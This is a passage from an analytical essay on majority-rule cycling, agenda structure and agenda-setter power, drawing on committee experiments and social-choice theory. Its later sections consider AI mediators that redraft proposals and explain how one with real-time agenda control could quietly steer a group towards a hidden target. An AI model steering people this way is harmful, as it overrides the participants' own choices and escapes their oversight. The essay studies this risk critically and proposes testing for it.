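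When the groups decided for themselves when to stop, removing the unbeaten option added about three rounds. All 24 groups without an unbeaten option, including some that worked under a third stopping rule, still reached a Pareto-optimal outcome, and none chose anything like the (12,1) budget.

Some groups did revisit old options. But one that went from (30,70) to (51,87) and straight back had an unbeaten option throughout. Other experiments also suggest that such an equilibrium matters less than the theory implies. In McKelvey and Ordeshook's vote-trading experiments, committees chose the unbeaten option less than half the time, and the two concluded that having such an option does not by itself determine a committee's choice. Jan Sauermann later tested how stable the equilibria are by using Fiorina and Plott's design with twenty rounds of voting. Outcomes drifted away from the unbeaten option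 over time, and committees without one behaved much the same as those with one.

If an equilibrium isn't what makes these groups settle, participants' comments in the Georgia experiment suggest that fairness is part of the reason. One group without an unbeaten option adopted the first proposal unanimously and adjourned at once, and its members described the result as fair. In the group that never moved, the first proposer waited until time had almost run out and then proposed his own ideal point. Three of the others stood to gain at least 58 cents each, but two of those three voted no. One explained that they could not stand "letting E win after waiting us all out".

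Voters like these are unlikely to follow McKelvey's path across the map. They sometimes refuse an improvement because they dislike how someone obtained it, and sometimes stop at an outcome that a majority could still improve on.

These experiments are limited as evidence about mediated discussion because the members had fixed preferences, so they could not persuade one another, and there were only two issues. Fiorina and Plott also found that groups playing for high stakes behaved quite differently from groups playing for much lower ones. The stable behaviour they reported is therefore best established for people with money at stake. A non-binding discussion may be closer to their low-stakes condition.

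Open voting can also take a while to settle. Fiorina and Plott considered what would have happened if they had declared an option final once it had beaten five others, as earlier experimenters had done. Assuming that members behaved the same way, 17 of 40 outcomes from the series with an unbeaten option would have been different. Even in that series, an option could beat five rivals and then lose to another, so a long winning streak is poor evidence that a group has finished.

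### What rules and talk change

Structure may still help groups that can settle without much of it. *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability* reports an experiment with bicameralism, a rule under which a change needs majorities in two separate chambers. More outcomes can be stable under this rule because an alternative that only one chamber prefers cannot pass. Where the two chambers created an equilibrium, outcomes clustered closely around it, which supports the second premise of the coherence case.

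Issue-by-issue voting was less dependable. In an experiment published in 1984, McKelvey and Ordeshook had five-member committees vote on one issue at a time and varied how easily the members could communicate. Shepsle's model predicts that a committee will choose the median position on each issue whether or not its members talk, but talking let members reach outcomes away from the median. McKelvey and Ordeshook concluded that anyone who studies procedural rules has to consider people's ability and incentive to get around them.

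A and C can move from (4,0) to (3,1) by trading votes, because each of the two steps is legal. A still has a reason to back out after the first vote, but breaking a promise made in person is uncomfortable. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments communicated only through the system, which makes such deals much harder. A mediator that hosts a live conversation would make them easier.

When the status quo enters the voting also matters. Rick Wilson studied this in committee experiments in the 1980s. Fiorina and Plott's groups used a forward agenda, in which each proposal faces the current status quo and replaces it if it wins. In a backward agenda, the proposals face one another first, and the winner then faces the original status quo.

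The path from (4,0) to (12,1) works only under a forward agenda. Suppose A, B and C consider the same three proposals under a backward agenda:

- (10,7) beats (0,3), with the votes of B and C.
- (12,1) beats (10,7), with the votes of A and B.
- (4,0) beats (12,1) unanimously.

A backward agenda can only produce the status quo or something that a majority prefers to it. Whoever arranges the earlier votes can still influence which of those outcomes the group gets. But the backward agenda rules out the worst paths, and a clerk can apply it without discretion.

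### Cycles in elections and surveys

Cycles are much rarer in elections than the word "pervasive" suggests. In the usual theoretical baseline, each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking of the options. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle occurs only if the three voters hold the rankings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, or the same pattern in reverse. Each pattern can be divided among the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6 per cent, produce a cycle. Wilson (1982), in *Institutional Effects on Committee Behavior*, gives this figure and notes that the probability rises only to about 9 per cent as the number of voters grows. With more options it rises further, slowly approaching certainty.

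Real voters don't pick rankings at random, which usually makes cycles less likely. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, calls the baseline a "knife-edge" result, because small systematic departures from equal probability can drive the chance of a cycle to zero in a large electorate. Suppose each of 10,001 voters has a 52 per cent chance of preferring x to y. The expected margin for x is about 400 votes, while chance typically shifts the margin by only about 100, so x is almost certain to win a majority. If y has a similar edge over z, and x over z, the group will almost certainly rank the options x-y-z. In a group of five, a 52 per cent chance has little effect on the outcome. If z were instead slightly favoured over x, the edges would form a loop, and a large electorate would almost certainly cycle. List considers such patterns more contrived than the ones that prevent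 cycles.

The counts are broadly consistent with this. In 2014 Adrian van Deemen pooled earlier studies covering 265 elections of all sizes and found 25 with a cycle, about 9 per cent. That is probably too high for elections in general, since people are more likely to write about an election that contains a cycle. More recently, Andrew Myers analysed over 10,000 non-political polls from an online voting service that he runs. About 17 per cent of the polls with at least 10 voters contained a cycle, compared with about 2 per cent of those with at least 100. Cycles do occur in political elections, such as the 2021 race for a Minneapolis city council seat, in which the ranked ballots put three candidates in a cycle.

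Elections seldom cycle, even though choices over several issues almost always lack an unbeaten option, mainly because voters in an election compare a handful of candidates, while a budget can take any value. Suppose A, B and C choose from a shortlist of (4,0), (4,4) and (4,8). A and B prefer (4,0) to each of the others, so it is the Condorcet winner. With the same preferences, (3,1) would still beat (4,0), but nobody can propose it because it isn't on the list. The number of possible packages also grows quickly with the number of questions. Ten yes-or-no questions can be combined in 1,024 ways, and it would be surprising if one package beat all the rest.

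The low election figures therefore don't clearly support either side. They suggest that cycling is uncommon once a group has a short list of options. But party nominations, ballot rules or a committee produced that list, and these are forms of agenda structure, so a sceptic of the coherence case can't cite elections as examples of open majority rule working without agenda structure. The figures are directly relevant to a mediator that shows a group three or four drafts, because choosing among them is much more like an election than like setting an open-ended budget.

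### Riker's historical cases

Riker thought cycles had shaped political history. His 1982 book *Liberalism against Populism* presents several cases, many of them from Congress. One concerned a 1956 bill to help states build schools. Congressman Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment denying the money to states with segregated schools. The House of Representatives adopted the amendment and then voted down the amended bill.

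Riker read this as a cycle in which one majority preferred the original bill to no bill, another preferred the amended bill to the original, and a third preferred no bill to the amended one. But the House never voted on the original bill against no bill, so Riker had to infer how that vote would have gone. If the original bill would have failed too, there was no cycle.

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie went through Riker's cases and argued that Riker repeatedly attributed preferences to politicians that the historical evidence does not support, and that more plausible preferences yield no cycle. List counts Mackie's book among several works suggesting that cycles are rare in practice.

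A defender of Riker can reply that Mackie has shown only that the cases are unproven, not that no cycles occurred. Legislative records contain only the votes taken, and at least one of the comparisons that make up a cycle usually never came to a vote. Rules can also hide a cycle completely. If A, B and C used issue-by-issue voting from (4,0), the minutes would show a few failed motions and a stable budget, with no trace of the majority that wanted (3,1). A historian could not tell from those minutes whether harmonious preferences or effective rules had kept the budget stable.

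Hidden cycles remain possible on this reply, but that isn't enough to support the coherence case. Someone who claims that removing structure leads to chaos should be able to point to groups that lacked structure and fell into chaos. Riker's cases can't be examples of this, even if he read them correctly, because they come from legislatures with elaborate rules. The laboratory committees come closer to open majority rule, and they mostly settled.

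### Whether deliberation reduces cycling

Riker's sceptics have also suggested that discussion can prevent cycles without restricting anyone's proposals. The political theorist David Miller (2003) argued that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked, so that Black's theorem applies. Preferences are single-peaked when everyone places the options in the same order from left to right and likes each option less the further it is from their favourite.

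John Dryzek and Christian List developed the idea further in 2003. As List explains it, discussion first leads people to agree on the dimension along which they disagree. They then agree on where each option lies along it, and finally each person works out which position they prefer. For example, people discussing energy may realize that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. They can still disagree about which to choose, but someone who wants wind will now tend to rank gas second. List calls this agreement about the terms of a disagreement a meta-consensus.

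*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea with data from nine Deliberative Polls. In each, a random sample of the public answered a questionnaire, spent a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts, and then answered the same questions again. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and whether Australia should become a republic. Between 132 and 343 people ranked three to five options on each issue.

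The measure was the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked along one common ordering of the options. If rankings have no ties, this share is at least two-thirds with three options and at least one-third with four.

| Prior public attention to the issue | Number of issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
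| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

Across all 13 issues the average rise was 0.101, so about ten more people in every hundred came to share a common ordering. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property-tax revenue. The average rise was 0.147 among people who knew more about the issue at the end and 0.052 among the rest. First choices became slightly more divided on average, so the change did not come simply from people coming to agree.

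An additional experiment in New Haven supports the view that discussion causes such shifts. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first and half discussed it second. In each half, most or all of the shift on revenue sharing came while that half was discussing it, so earlier reading or reflection at home probably wasn't the main cause.

A Condorcet winner existed on all 13 issues both before and after deliberation. This wasn't the study's main focus, but it is the most important result for the coherence case. There were no cycles at the top for discussion to remove, so the study shows that deliberation reduced a risk factor for cycling, not that it reduced cycling itself. Deliberation did change which option was the Condorcet winner on eight of the 13 issues, so it made a large difference to what these groups would have chosen.

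The results are also weak evidence about packages, because the organizers wrote the lists of options and single-peakedness along one line doesn't carry over to a map with two or more dimensions. A, B and C cycle even though each has a single favourite budget. However the three packages in the original cycle are ordered, only two of the three people have single-peaked preferences, which is the lowest possible share for three options. Their preferences also fail a weaker condition that List describes, which requires each set of three options to include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last.

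Discussion could stop this particular cycle by persuading everyone to judge the packages by their bus budgets alone. C would then rank (4,0) first, since it matches C's preferred bus budget exactly, and B would rank it second, after (5,3). (4,0) would beat both rivals, because A and C prefer it to (5,3) and B and C prefer it to (3,1). But C's wish for parks would no longer count. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, critically examine the idea that this kind of agreement is an easier goal than full consensus. The example shows one reason for caution, which is that agreeing on what a decision is about can settle much of the decision.

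We don't know whether an AI mediator would have the same effect as a Deliberative Poll. Participants in a poll argue face to face and question experts, while those in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote privately and read drafts. A draft might help people see a common dimension, or it might hide the lack of one.

### Why large groups are usually more stable

Group size matters for choices over packages as well as for elections. In a larger group, the median lines tend to bunch together, which shrinks the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A single vote then cannot take the group as far from the centre.

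Suppose the members are a random sample from a population whose ideal points are spread around a centre in a bell-shaped pattern, with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. The median of a sample of n people, measured in any one direction, typically misses the centre by about

1.25σ / √n

Each median line passes through such a median, so the lines draw closer together at this rate, and the yolk shrinks with them. If σ is 4 million, the typical miss is about 2.2 million in a group of five, 1 million in a group of 25, 0.35 million in a group of 200 and 0.16 million in a group of 1,000. The yolk's radius is somewhat larger than the typical miss, because the circle must reach even the lines that miss by the most. Quadrupling the group still roughly halves the radius.

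The word "usually" is needed because the formula assumes that opinion has a single centre. If a hundred people shared each of A's, B's and C's ideal points, the group would have 300 members but the same median lines as before, so its yolk would be no smaller. Adding people shrinks the yolk when they fill in the middle of the map rather than join one of three equal and distant camps.

A small yolk also predicts outcomes only roughly. In the Georgia experiment, only seven of the 24 groups without an unbeaten option ended inside it, although all of them avoided Pareto-dominated outcomes. Those groups had five members each, about as few as in most of the Habermas Machine experiments. Pooling the rankings of 200 people would normally give a mediator a more stable electorate than running forty separate groups of five.

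### How urgent agenda structure is

The case for agenda structure is strongest when a small group with three distinct camps builds packages freely and can keep amending them. A mediator that turns every critique into a new proposal, with no limit on rounds, would put a group in roughly this position. Even then, the experiments suggest that the group is more likely to need extra rounds and backtrack somewhat than to vote endlessly. A backward agenda would also prevent the group from ending up with anything a majority likes less than the status quo. The case is weakest when many people rank a few finished drafts once.

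The drawbacks of structure matter more if the instability it prevents is mild. List cites a warning by the political theorist David van Mill that stability may not follow if participation in deliberation is too open, but that rules that are too tight undermine the freedom and equality that make the outcome legitimate. Unrestricted control of the agenda is a lot to give a mediator just to save a committee three rounds of voting, particularly if that control lets the mediator choose the outcome.

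## What happens when one agenda-setter has discretion

The quickest way to give a group a structure-induced equilibrium is to let only one person make proposals. Suppose only a convenor may make proposals, and may propose anything at any time. Once the status quo is the convenor's own ideal point, the convenor wants no change and nobody else can propose one, so the outcome stays in place no matter how many majorities would like to replace it. A single agenda-setter with complete discretion can therefore stop the cycling, as the coherence case claims, but the problem is that the voting stops at the agenda-setter's own ideal point.

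### From (4,0) to (9,6)

Suppose the convenor has no vote and wants to spend 9 million on buses and 6 million on parks. The status quo is (4,0). Proposing (9,6) right away would fail because A and B both prefer (4,0), so the convenor proposes (2,2) first. The table gives the distance from each participant's ideal point to these budgets.

| Participant | to (4,0) | to (2,2) | to (9,6) | to (5.8, 4.4) |
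|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (0,0) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 10.82 | 7.28 |
| B, at (8,0) | 4.00 | 6.32 | 6.08 | 4.92 |
| C, at (4,8) | 8.00 | 6.32 | 5.39 | 4.02 |

If the voters are myopic, two votes are enough:

- (2,2) beats (4,0), with the votes of A and C.
- (9,6) beats (2,2), with the votes of B and C.

The convenor then makes no more proposals. A and B prefer the budget they started with, and all three participants prefer (5.8, 4.4) to the budget they now have. Under open majority rule, someone would propose (5.8, 4.4) and it would pass unanimously. Here only the convenor can make proposals, so (5.8, 4.4) never comes to a vote and the Pareto-dominated budget becomes permanent.

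### Voters who look ahead

A would not vote for (2,2) if A expected (9,6) to be proposed next. Suppose everyone knows the convenor will propose (2,2) and then (9,6). If (2,2) passes, (9,6) will beat it. If (2,2) fails, (9,6) will lose to (4,0). The first vote is in effect a choice between (9,6) and (4,0), so A and B vote against (2,2) and keep the original budget.

Nicholas Miller's 1980 concept of covering helps show how far this kind of foresight protects a group. An option x covers an option y if a majority prefers x to y and every option that beats x also beats y. In terms of win sets, W(y) contains x and everything in W(x). The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers. An uncovered option beats every other option either directly or in two steps, by beating something that beats the other option.

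In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, a 1981 conference paper published in 1984, Shepsle and Weingast studied majority rule when everyone acts strategically. They concluded that the way a body constructs its agenda constrains what majorities can bring about. Their best-known result concerns a fixed agenda, a sequence of proposals that is set before voting starts and does not change in response to the results. If the voters are sophisticated, an agenda-setter who uses a fixed agenda can obtain only options that the initial status quo does not cover.

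This limit rules out some of the worst outcomes. Everyone prefers (4,0) to (12,1), so any budget that beats (4,0) also beats (12,1). This means that (4,0) covers (12,1), so no fixed agenda starting from (4,0) can lead sophisticated voters to (12,1), although three votes were enough to lead myopic voters there.

But the limit does not rule out (9,6). The budget (2,2) beats (4,0) but loses to (9,6), so (4,0) does not cover (9,6). The convenor only has to reverse the order and announce that the group will vote on (9,6) first and (2,2) second. If (9,6) passes, it will survive the second vote. If it fails, (2,2) will replace (4,0). The first vote is in effect a choice between (9,6) and (2,2), and B and C choose (9,6). B would rather have stayed at (4,0), but that is no longer a possible result.

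The uncovered set would exclude (9,6), because (5.8, 4.4) covers it. Shepsle and Weingast's limit is looser, since it excludes an option only if the status quo covers it. A better budget doesn't protect the voters if it never reaches the agenda. Banks (1985) showed in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* that even when the agenda is complete, the uncovered set may include options that sophisticated voters would never select, and gave a method for removing them.

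### Where committees without a convenor end up

For years, researchers could draw the uncovered set only in the simplest cases. Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017), in *The uncovered set and its applications*, describe how cheap computing changed this. Their program lays a grid over the map of possible outcomes, removes every grid point that another point covers, and then repeats this on a finer grid.

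In *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used*, Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2006) applied the method to older committee experiments. In Fiorina and Plott's series without an unbeaten option, 12 of the 15 groups chose a point inside the uncovered set and one chose a point very close to it. The uncovered set did better than any of the 16 theories Fiorina and Plott had tested on their data.

The researchers then ran 103 sessions of their own, reported in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2008). The groups of five used computers and could exchange anonymous messages without limit. The groups of 35 used paper and could communicate little or not at all. In every session the agenda was open, with proposers chosen at random, and the group could vote to adjourn after each proposal.

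| Group | Sessions | Outcomes inside the uncovered set | Inside it or within one grid unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, first set of ideal points | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Five members, second set | 28 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 members, first set | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 members, second set | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive because that uncovered set filled 64 per cent of the area of Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the second row, the set filled only 18 per cent and still contained 17 of the 28 results. The abstract's claim that outcomes "overwhelmingly lie in or near" the set seems overstated for the large groups, although the set clearly has some predictive value. Bianco and colleagues also found that outcomes inside it were not necessarily stable. An open committee may keep moving from one outcome to another, but it tends to stay among fairly reasonable ones.

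None of these committees had a convenor, so they provide a baseline for judging a convenor's effect. Bianco and colleagues recommend using the uncovered set this way. If an outcome favours a legislature's leaders, observers need to know what the members would have chosen without those leaders before crediting agenda control. A group that finished at (9,6), well outside the set, would be better evidence of a convenor's influence than one that finished in the middle.

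### Choosing each proposal after the last vote

A convenor with full discretion can choose each proposal after seeing how the last vote went, instead of announcing the agenda in advance. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied this arrangement, which they call real-time agenda control. Their voters are sophisticated and know how many rounds remain. The setter has no vote and cannot make binding promises about later proposals. It is not obvious whether this setter should do better or worse than one with a fixed agenda, since flexibility helps but being unable to commit could hurt.

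They illustrate the answer with three voters and four options. The setter ranks the options w, x, y, z, from best to worst. The voters rank them as follows:

- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

The status quo is z, the setter's least favourite. All three voters prefer z to w, the setter's favourite. Even so, w wins if there are three rounds of voting.

The setter and voters reason backwards from the last round. If z is still in place then, only y can beat it, so the setter proposes y, and voters 2 and 3 accept. With two rounds, the setter proposes y at once. Rejecting it leads to y in the last round, while accepting it leads to x. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so they accept. With three rounds, rejecting the first proposal leads to x and accepting it leads to w, so voters 1 and 3 accept.

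| Rounds available | Effective choice in the first vote | Who prefers the first option | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | y or z | Voters 2 and 3 | y |
| Two | x or y | Voters 1 and 2 | x |
| Three | w or x | Voters 1 and 3 | w |

In the three-round version, voter 1 votes to replace z with y, despite liking z best and y least, because voting no would lead to x rather than z. All the voters would gain from a pact to reject every proposal. But everyone knows from the start that voters 2 and 3 would want to break it in the last round, when they could have y instead of z. The setter has power because the voters can't commit to the pact, even though none of them makes a mistake.

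The setter can also do this much less conspicuously than through three successive votes. With three rounds available, the setter could propose w immediately, and it would pass because rejecting it would lead to x. The minutes would then record a single vote in which a majority gave up z for something every voter likes less.

A fixed agenda would get this setter only as far as x, because z covers w. But a group is not always safer when its convenor has to publish the agenda in advance, as the budget example shows. Suppose the convenor who wants (9,6) has real-time control and cannot commit to a later proposal. The convenor can no longer credibly threaten to propose (2,2) next, because if (4,0) survives to the last round, the convenor will do better by proposing about (8.7, 3.9), which B and C will accept. A and B both prefer that budget to (9,6), so they reject (9,6) when it comes up earlier.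 With two or more rounds, the group ends up at about (7.9, 5.3).

| Voters and agenda | Four options, starting from z | Budgets, starting from (4,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic voters, fixed agenda | w | (9,6) |
| Sophisticated voters, fixed agenda | x | (9,6) |
| Sophisticated voters, real-time control | w | About (7.9, 5.3) |

A fixed agenda in this sense is a list of particular proposals, so someone with a stake in the outcome can write it to suit themselves. Issue-by-issue voting is a different kind of constraint because it doesn't specify a budget and applies equally to everyone's motions. Replacing a convenor's discretion with a list the same convenor wrote may achieve nothing or make matters worse.

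### When the setter always wins

Ali and colleagues trace the difference between the two examples to a condition they call manipulability. A decision is manipulable if, for every option other than the setter's favourite, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. Given enough rounds, a setter with real-time control then gets their favourite option, or something arbitrarily close to it, from any starting point. If the condition fails, the setter falls short from at least one starting point.

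The four options meet the condition because the setter and a majority prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x. The budget decision does not meet it, because at (7.9, 5.3) no change would please both the convenor and two of the participants.

The number of issues explains why. From any status quo, small changes at right angles to the direction the convenor wants to go make almost no difference to the convenor. With three issues, these sideways changes form a plane, and some majority almost always wants to move somewhere on it. The only exception is the rare balance that Plott described. The convenor can offer that majority the move it wants, tilted very slightly towards the convenor's own ideal point. Both gain, and the convenor can then do the same from the new status quo.

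With only two issues, the sideways changes form a line, so there is a median voter. At (7.9, 5.3), that voter is A, who would lose from any sideways move, while B and C want to move in opposite directions, so the convenor has no majority to recruit. With two issues, manipulability always fails when the convenor's ideal point lies outside the region enclosed by the voters' ideal points, as (9,6) does. With three or more issues, lying outside that region no longer limits the convenor, even if the voters mostly agree with one another. Manipulability then fails only in special arrangements, such as when four ideal points lie in one plane.

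A stuck convenor can therefore gain by bundling, which means adding another issue to the decision. Suppose the convenor at (7.9, 5.3) adds cycle lanes to buses and parks. Even if the group already spends exactly what the convenor wants on cycle lanes, disagreements over that spending create majorities that the convenor can use to change the other two budgets. If everyone wanted to spend the same amount on cycle lanes, adding them would not help.

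Adding money to a decision works even better. Suppose A, B and C each hold 3 million of a 9 million fund, and the convenor, who holds nothing, may propose any new division. The results below leave out the token payments that break ties.

| Rounds available | A | B | C | Convenor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| One | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Two | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

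With one round, the convenor takes C's share and wins the votes of A and B with a token extra payment. With two rounds, C expects nothing, so C will accept a token payment to support taking B's share too. With three, both B and C expect nothing, and together they can vote away A's share. Ali and colleagues prove that three rounds are enough in any such problem if a proposal needs no more than a two-thirds majority to pass. Higher thresholds require more rounds, but never more than the number of voters, as long as no voter has a veto.

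The argument depends on a known last round, which gives the convenor one final take-it-or-leave-it offer. Other researchers have found that the convenor's power is much more limited without one. A shrewd convenor would therefore prefer a few rounds to one round or an unlimited number, and has a reason to invent a deadline if none exists. Under real-time control, it generally doesn't matter whether accepting a proposal before the deadline ends the discussion or creates a new status quo, because the voters foresee the same result either way.

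These results assume ideally rational voters, who do arithmetic that few people would attempt. There is some evidence from real legislatures that control over procedure is valuable. Ali and colleagues cite findings that committee chairs in Congress have disproportionate influence on policy and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. Neither finding shows that anyone achieved the complete control the model predicts.

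### The flying club

Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a flying club that had to choose the size and composition of its aircraft fleet. Discussions had narrowed the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and the members were to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda, which they tried to use to influence the choice.

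The agenda in their theory is a series of votes between sets of options, and the way the options are divided into sets matters. For example, suppose A, B and C must choose among (4,0), (3,1) and (5,3), and each votes for whichever set contains their favourite. The group first votes between two sets. If the winning set contains two options, the group then votes between them.

| Opening question | Result of the first vote | Final outcome |
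|---|---|---|
| Should parks get any money? | Yes, with A and C | (5,3) |
| Should buses get more than 4 million? | No, with A and B | (3,1) |
| Should buses get less than 4 million? | No, with B and C | (4,0) |

All three questions sound neutral, but each leads to a different budget. These predictions depend on how people choose between sets of options. If each person instead voted to avoid the set containing their least favourite option, A and B would answer no to the first question, and the group would choose (4,0). *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) allows people to follow different decision rules, with each individual having some probability of following each one.

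The outcome of a single club meeting could easily have been chance, so Levine and Plott (1975) followed the meeting with several series of laboratory experiments. From these they concluded that the club's decision could not be dismissed as accidental. Their work is useful for judging the coherence case because it does not assume that voters are entirely myopic or perfectly sophisticated. A setter who understands roughly how people answer questions can influence the result without a chain of improbable proposals.

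### A mediator that redrafts after every vote

An AI mediator would have real-time agenda control if it alone could write drafts and it wrote each new one in response to how the group received the last. The Habermas Machine doesn't have this control because its designers fixed the protocol, but it does predict how people will rank a draft, which a convenor needs to know. If a system like this could also keep redrafting until it judged the result good enough, it would have most of the control it now lacks.

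Even a monopoly on proposals does not guarantee stability. Suppose a mediator with this monopoly and complete discretion over drafting has no view about the budget, and tries to help by redrafting in favour of whoever lost the last vote. The group starts at (4,0), where C is the least satisfied, so the mediator drafts (3,1). B objects, so it drafts (5,3), and when A objects, it drafts (4,0) again. Each draft passes, so the group repeats the original cycle. The convenor who wanted (9,6) produced stability because they had a fixed goal and stopped on reaching it. Discretion without a consistent goal can reproduce the disorder that, under the coherence case, it should prevent.

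This argument applies to any mediator that consistently prefers some outcomes and chooses its proposals accordingly, even if the preference isn't self-interested. An operator could instruct a mediator to favour cheap proposals, or training could leave it with a preference for certain kinds of draft. A mediator that aims for the highest predicted endorsement also has a favourite draft.

It must also know the participants' preferences well enough to find majorities. The route through (2,2) leaves little room for error, because B prefers (9,6) to (2,2) by only about 0.24 million. If B's ideal bus budget were 7.5 million instead of 8 million, B would vote the other way and the plan would fail. A cautious convenor could allow for this by using a more extreme detour, such as (1,1), which also beats (4,0) with the votes of A and C. B would then prefer (9,6) even with an ideal bus budget of 7.5 million.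 Poor information makes steering harder but doesn't necessarily prevent it. A paragraph of opinion probably reveals less about preferences than a payoff chart in a laboratory, but a mediator that sees votes and critiques after every draft can correct its estimates.

Rival proposers are a more serious obstacle. If any participant could put (5.8, 4.4) to a vote, it would defeat (9,6) immediately. Bianco and colleagues describe the United States Senate's 1974 debate over federal aid to schools. The Democratic leadership controlled the chamber and introduced a very liberal bill, but a series of amendments made it more conservative. The final version lay inside the uncovered set of the whole Senate but outside that of the majority party. The leaders could introduce the bill they wanted, but they could not preserve it because other senators could amend it.

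Participants may also follow their preferences less strictly than the models assume. People who suspect a mediator of steering them might vote against drafts they prefer, as two members did in the Georgia experiment, though they would first have to notice the steering. None of the experiments on agenda influence described here used an AI system as the convenor. A direct test would assign groups the same ideal points, give their mediators different hidden targets, and measure how far the final decisions moved towards each target.

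### A mediator that wants what is best for the group

A defender of discretion can accept all this and reply that the fault lay in the choice of convenor, who wanted (9,6). An AI mediator need not want anything for itself. Its designers could give it the goal of serving the group, and it would then use its control of the agenda to hold the group at a good outcome.

The budget example supports this reply quite well. Suppose the mediator wants the worst-off participant to be as close as possible to their ideal point. The best budget by that standard is (4,3), which is exactly 5 million away from each of the three ideal points. At (4,0), C was 8 million away. A and B would vote down (4,3) if it faced (4,0) directly, but the mediator can get there in two steps if the voters are myopic:

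- (3,1) beats (4,0), with the votes of A and C.
- (4,3) beats (3,1), with the votes of B and C.

Sophisticated voters would reach the same result. With one vote left, the best budget the mediator could get a majority to accept is about (3.1, 2.5) or its mirror image, (4.9, 2.5). Either way, two of the three participants prefer (4,3), so they will accept a first proposal that leads to it. The mediator then has no reason to propose anything else, and (4,3) is a structure-induced equilibrium. A bad convenor can use the same powers to override a majority, but this mediator uses them to help C, whom issue-by-issue voting leaves with no money for parks.

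This is a serious argument for giving a mediator discretion, but it is no longer about coherence. With the right convenor, (9,6) is as stable as (4,3), and (4,0) is as stable under issue-by-issue voting. Anyone who thinks (4,3) is the best of the three must be judging it by how it treats A, B and C. A and B could reasonably disagree, since (4,0) is closer to each of their ideal points and together they are a majority.

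The defence therefore needs an objective that the group has reason to accept. Minimizing the largest distance gives (4, 3), whereas minimizing the total distance gives about (4, 2.3). These budgets are close, but the two objectives reflect different ideas of fairness and could give budgets that are far apart in a larger or more divided group. Both calculations also assume that being 5 million away from an ideal budget is equally bad for everyone. Votes and rankings can't establish this, because they show which budget a person prefers but not how much they care.

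The mediator also has to know what people want, and participants have a reason to mislead it. Suppose C works out how the mediator chooses its target and claims to want 12 million for parks instead of 8 million. The budget that seems to treat everyone equally is now about (4, 5.3). C's true distance from the outcome falls from 5 to 2.7, while A's and B's distances rise to 6.7. Even a mediator with good intentions would steer the group towards this budget and defend it against every alternative.

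If the objective is precise enough to guard against some of these problems, the designers can publish it as a formula. The group could agree in advance to adopt the budget the formula selects, and a clerk could calculate (4,3) without any discretion over the agenda. If the objective is too vague to write down, the participants have little way of checking whether the mediator is pursuing it. The mediator heading for (4,3) first proposes (3,1), and the convenor heading for (9,6) first proposes (2,2). Both proposals look like modest compromises and pass with the votes of A and C.

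## What brings revision to an end

A mediator that may not decide for itself when to stop redrafting needs some other way to end it. A procedure can provide one by limiting what an objection can do, while still letting people object freely. Redrafting could then end even if someone always has a reason to want another draft, which is the coherence case's reason for predicting that it won't.

### Three ways to argue about a car

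In *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation*, Chung and Duggan (2019) modelled discussions in which one position replaces another through argument rather than voting. Everyone accepts how each argument ranks the positions. In their example, a family is choosing between three cars.

| Rank | Fuel economy | Cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Luxury sedan | Minivan | Sports car |
| Middle | Minivan | Sports car | Luxury sedan |
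| Worst | Sports car | Luxury sedan | Minivan |

Chung and Duggan call a discussion myopic when a new position replaces the current one whenever the argument under discussion favours it, whatever the family has said before. Suppose the family starts with the sports car. When they discuss fuel economy, they switch to the minivan and then the sedan. When they discuss cost, they switch back to the sports car and then to the minivan. When they discuss performance, they switch to the sedan and then, on the sixth change, return to the sports car.

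If every argument that could make a difference keeps coming up, a myopic discussion can end only at a position that no argument counts against. In this example, that position is a car that is best on all three criteria. Without such a car, the family's discussion never ends, and with a longer list it could repeatedly return to a car that is worse than another car on every criterion.

A proposal that beats every alternative in a majority vote can still face sound objections. In the buses-and-parks example, a bus budget of 4 million beats any other if the group votes on buses alone, but A still has a reason to want less and B a reason to want more. A mediator that redrafts after every sound objection could therefore go on revising for ever, even when the group has a Condorcet winner.

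Constructive discussion adds one restriction. Once an argument has justified a position, it can bring in a new one only if it ranks the new position higher than the old. Suppose the family starts with the sedan and switches to the minivan because it is cheaper. Nothing is cheaper than the minivan, so cost can't change the choice again. Performance then brings in the sports car, and fuel economy brings back the sedan. Now none of the three arguments can change the choice again, so the discussion ends.

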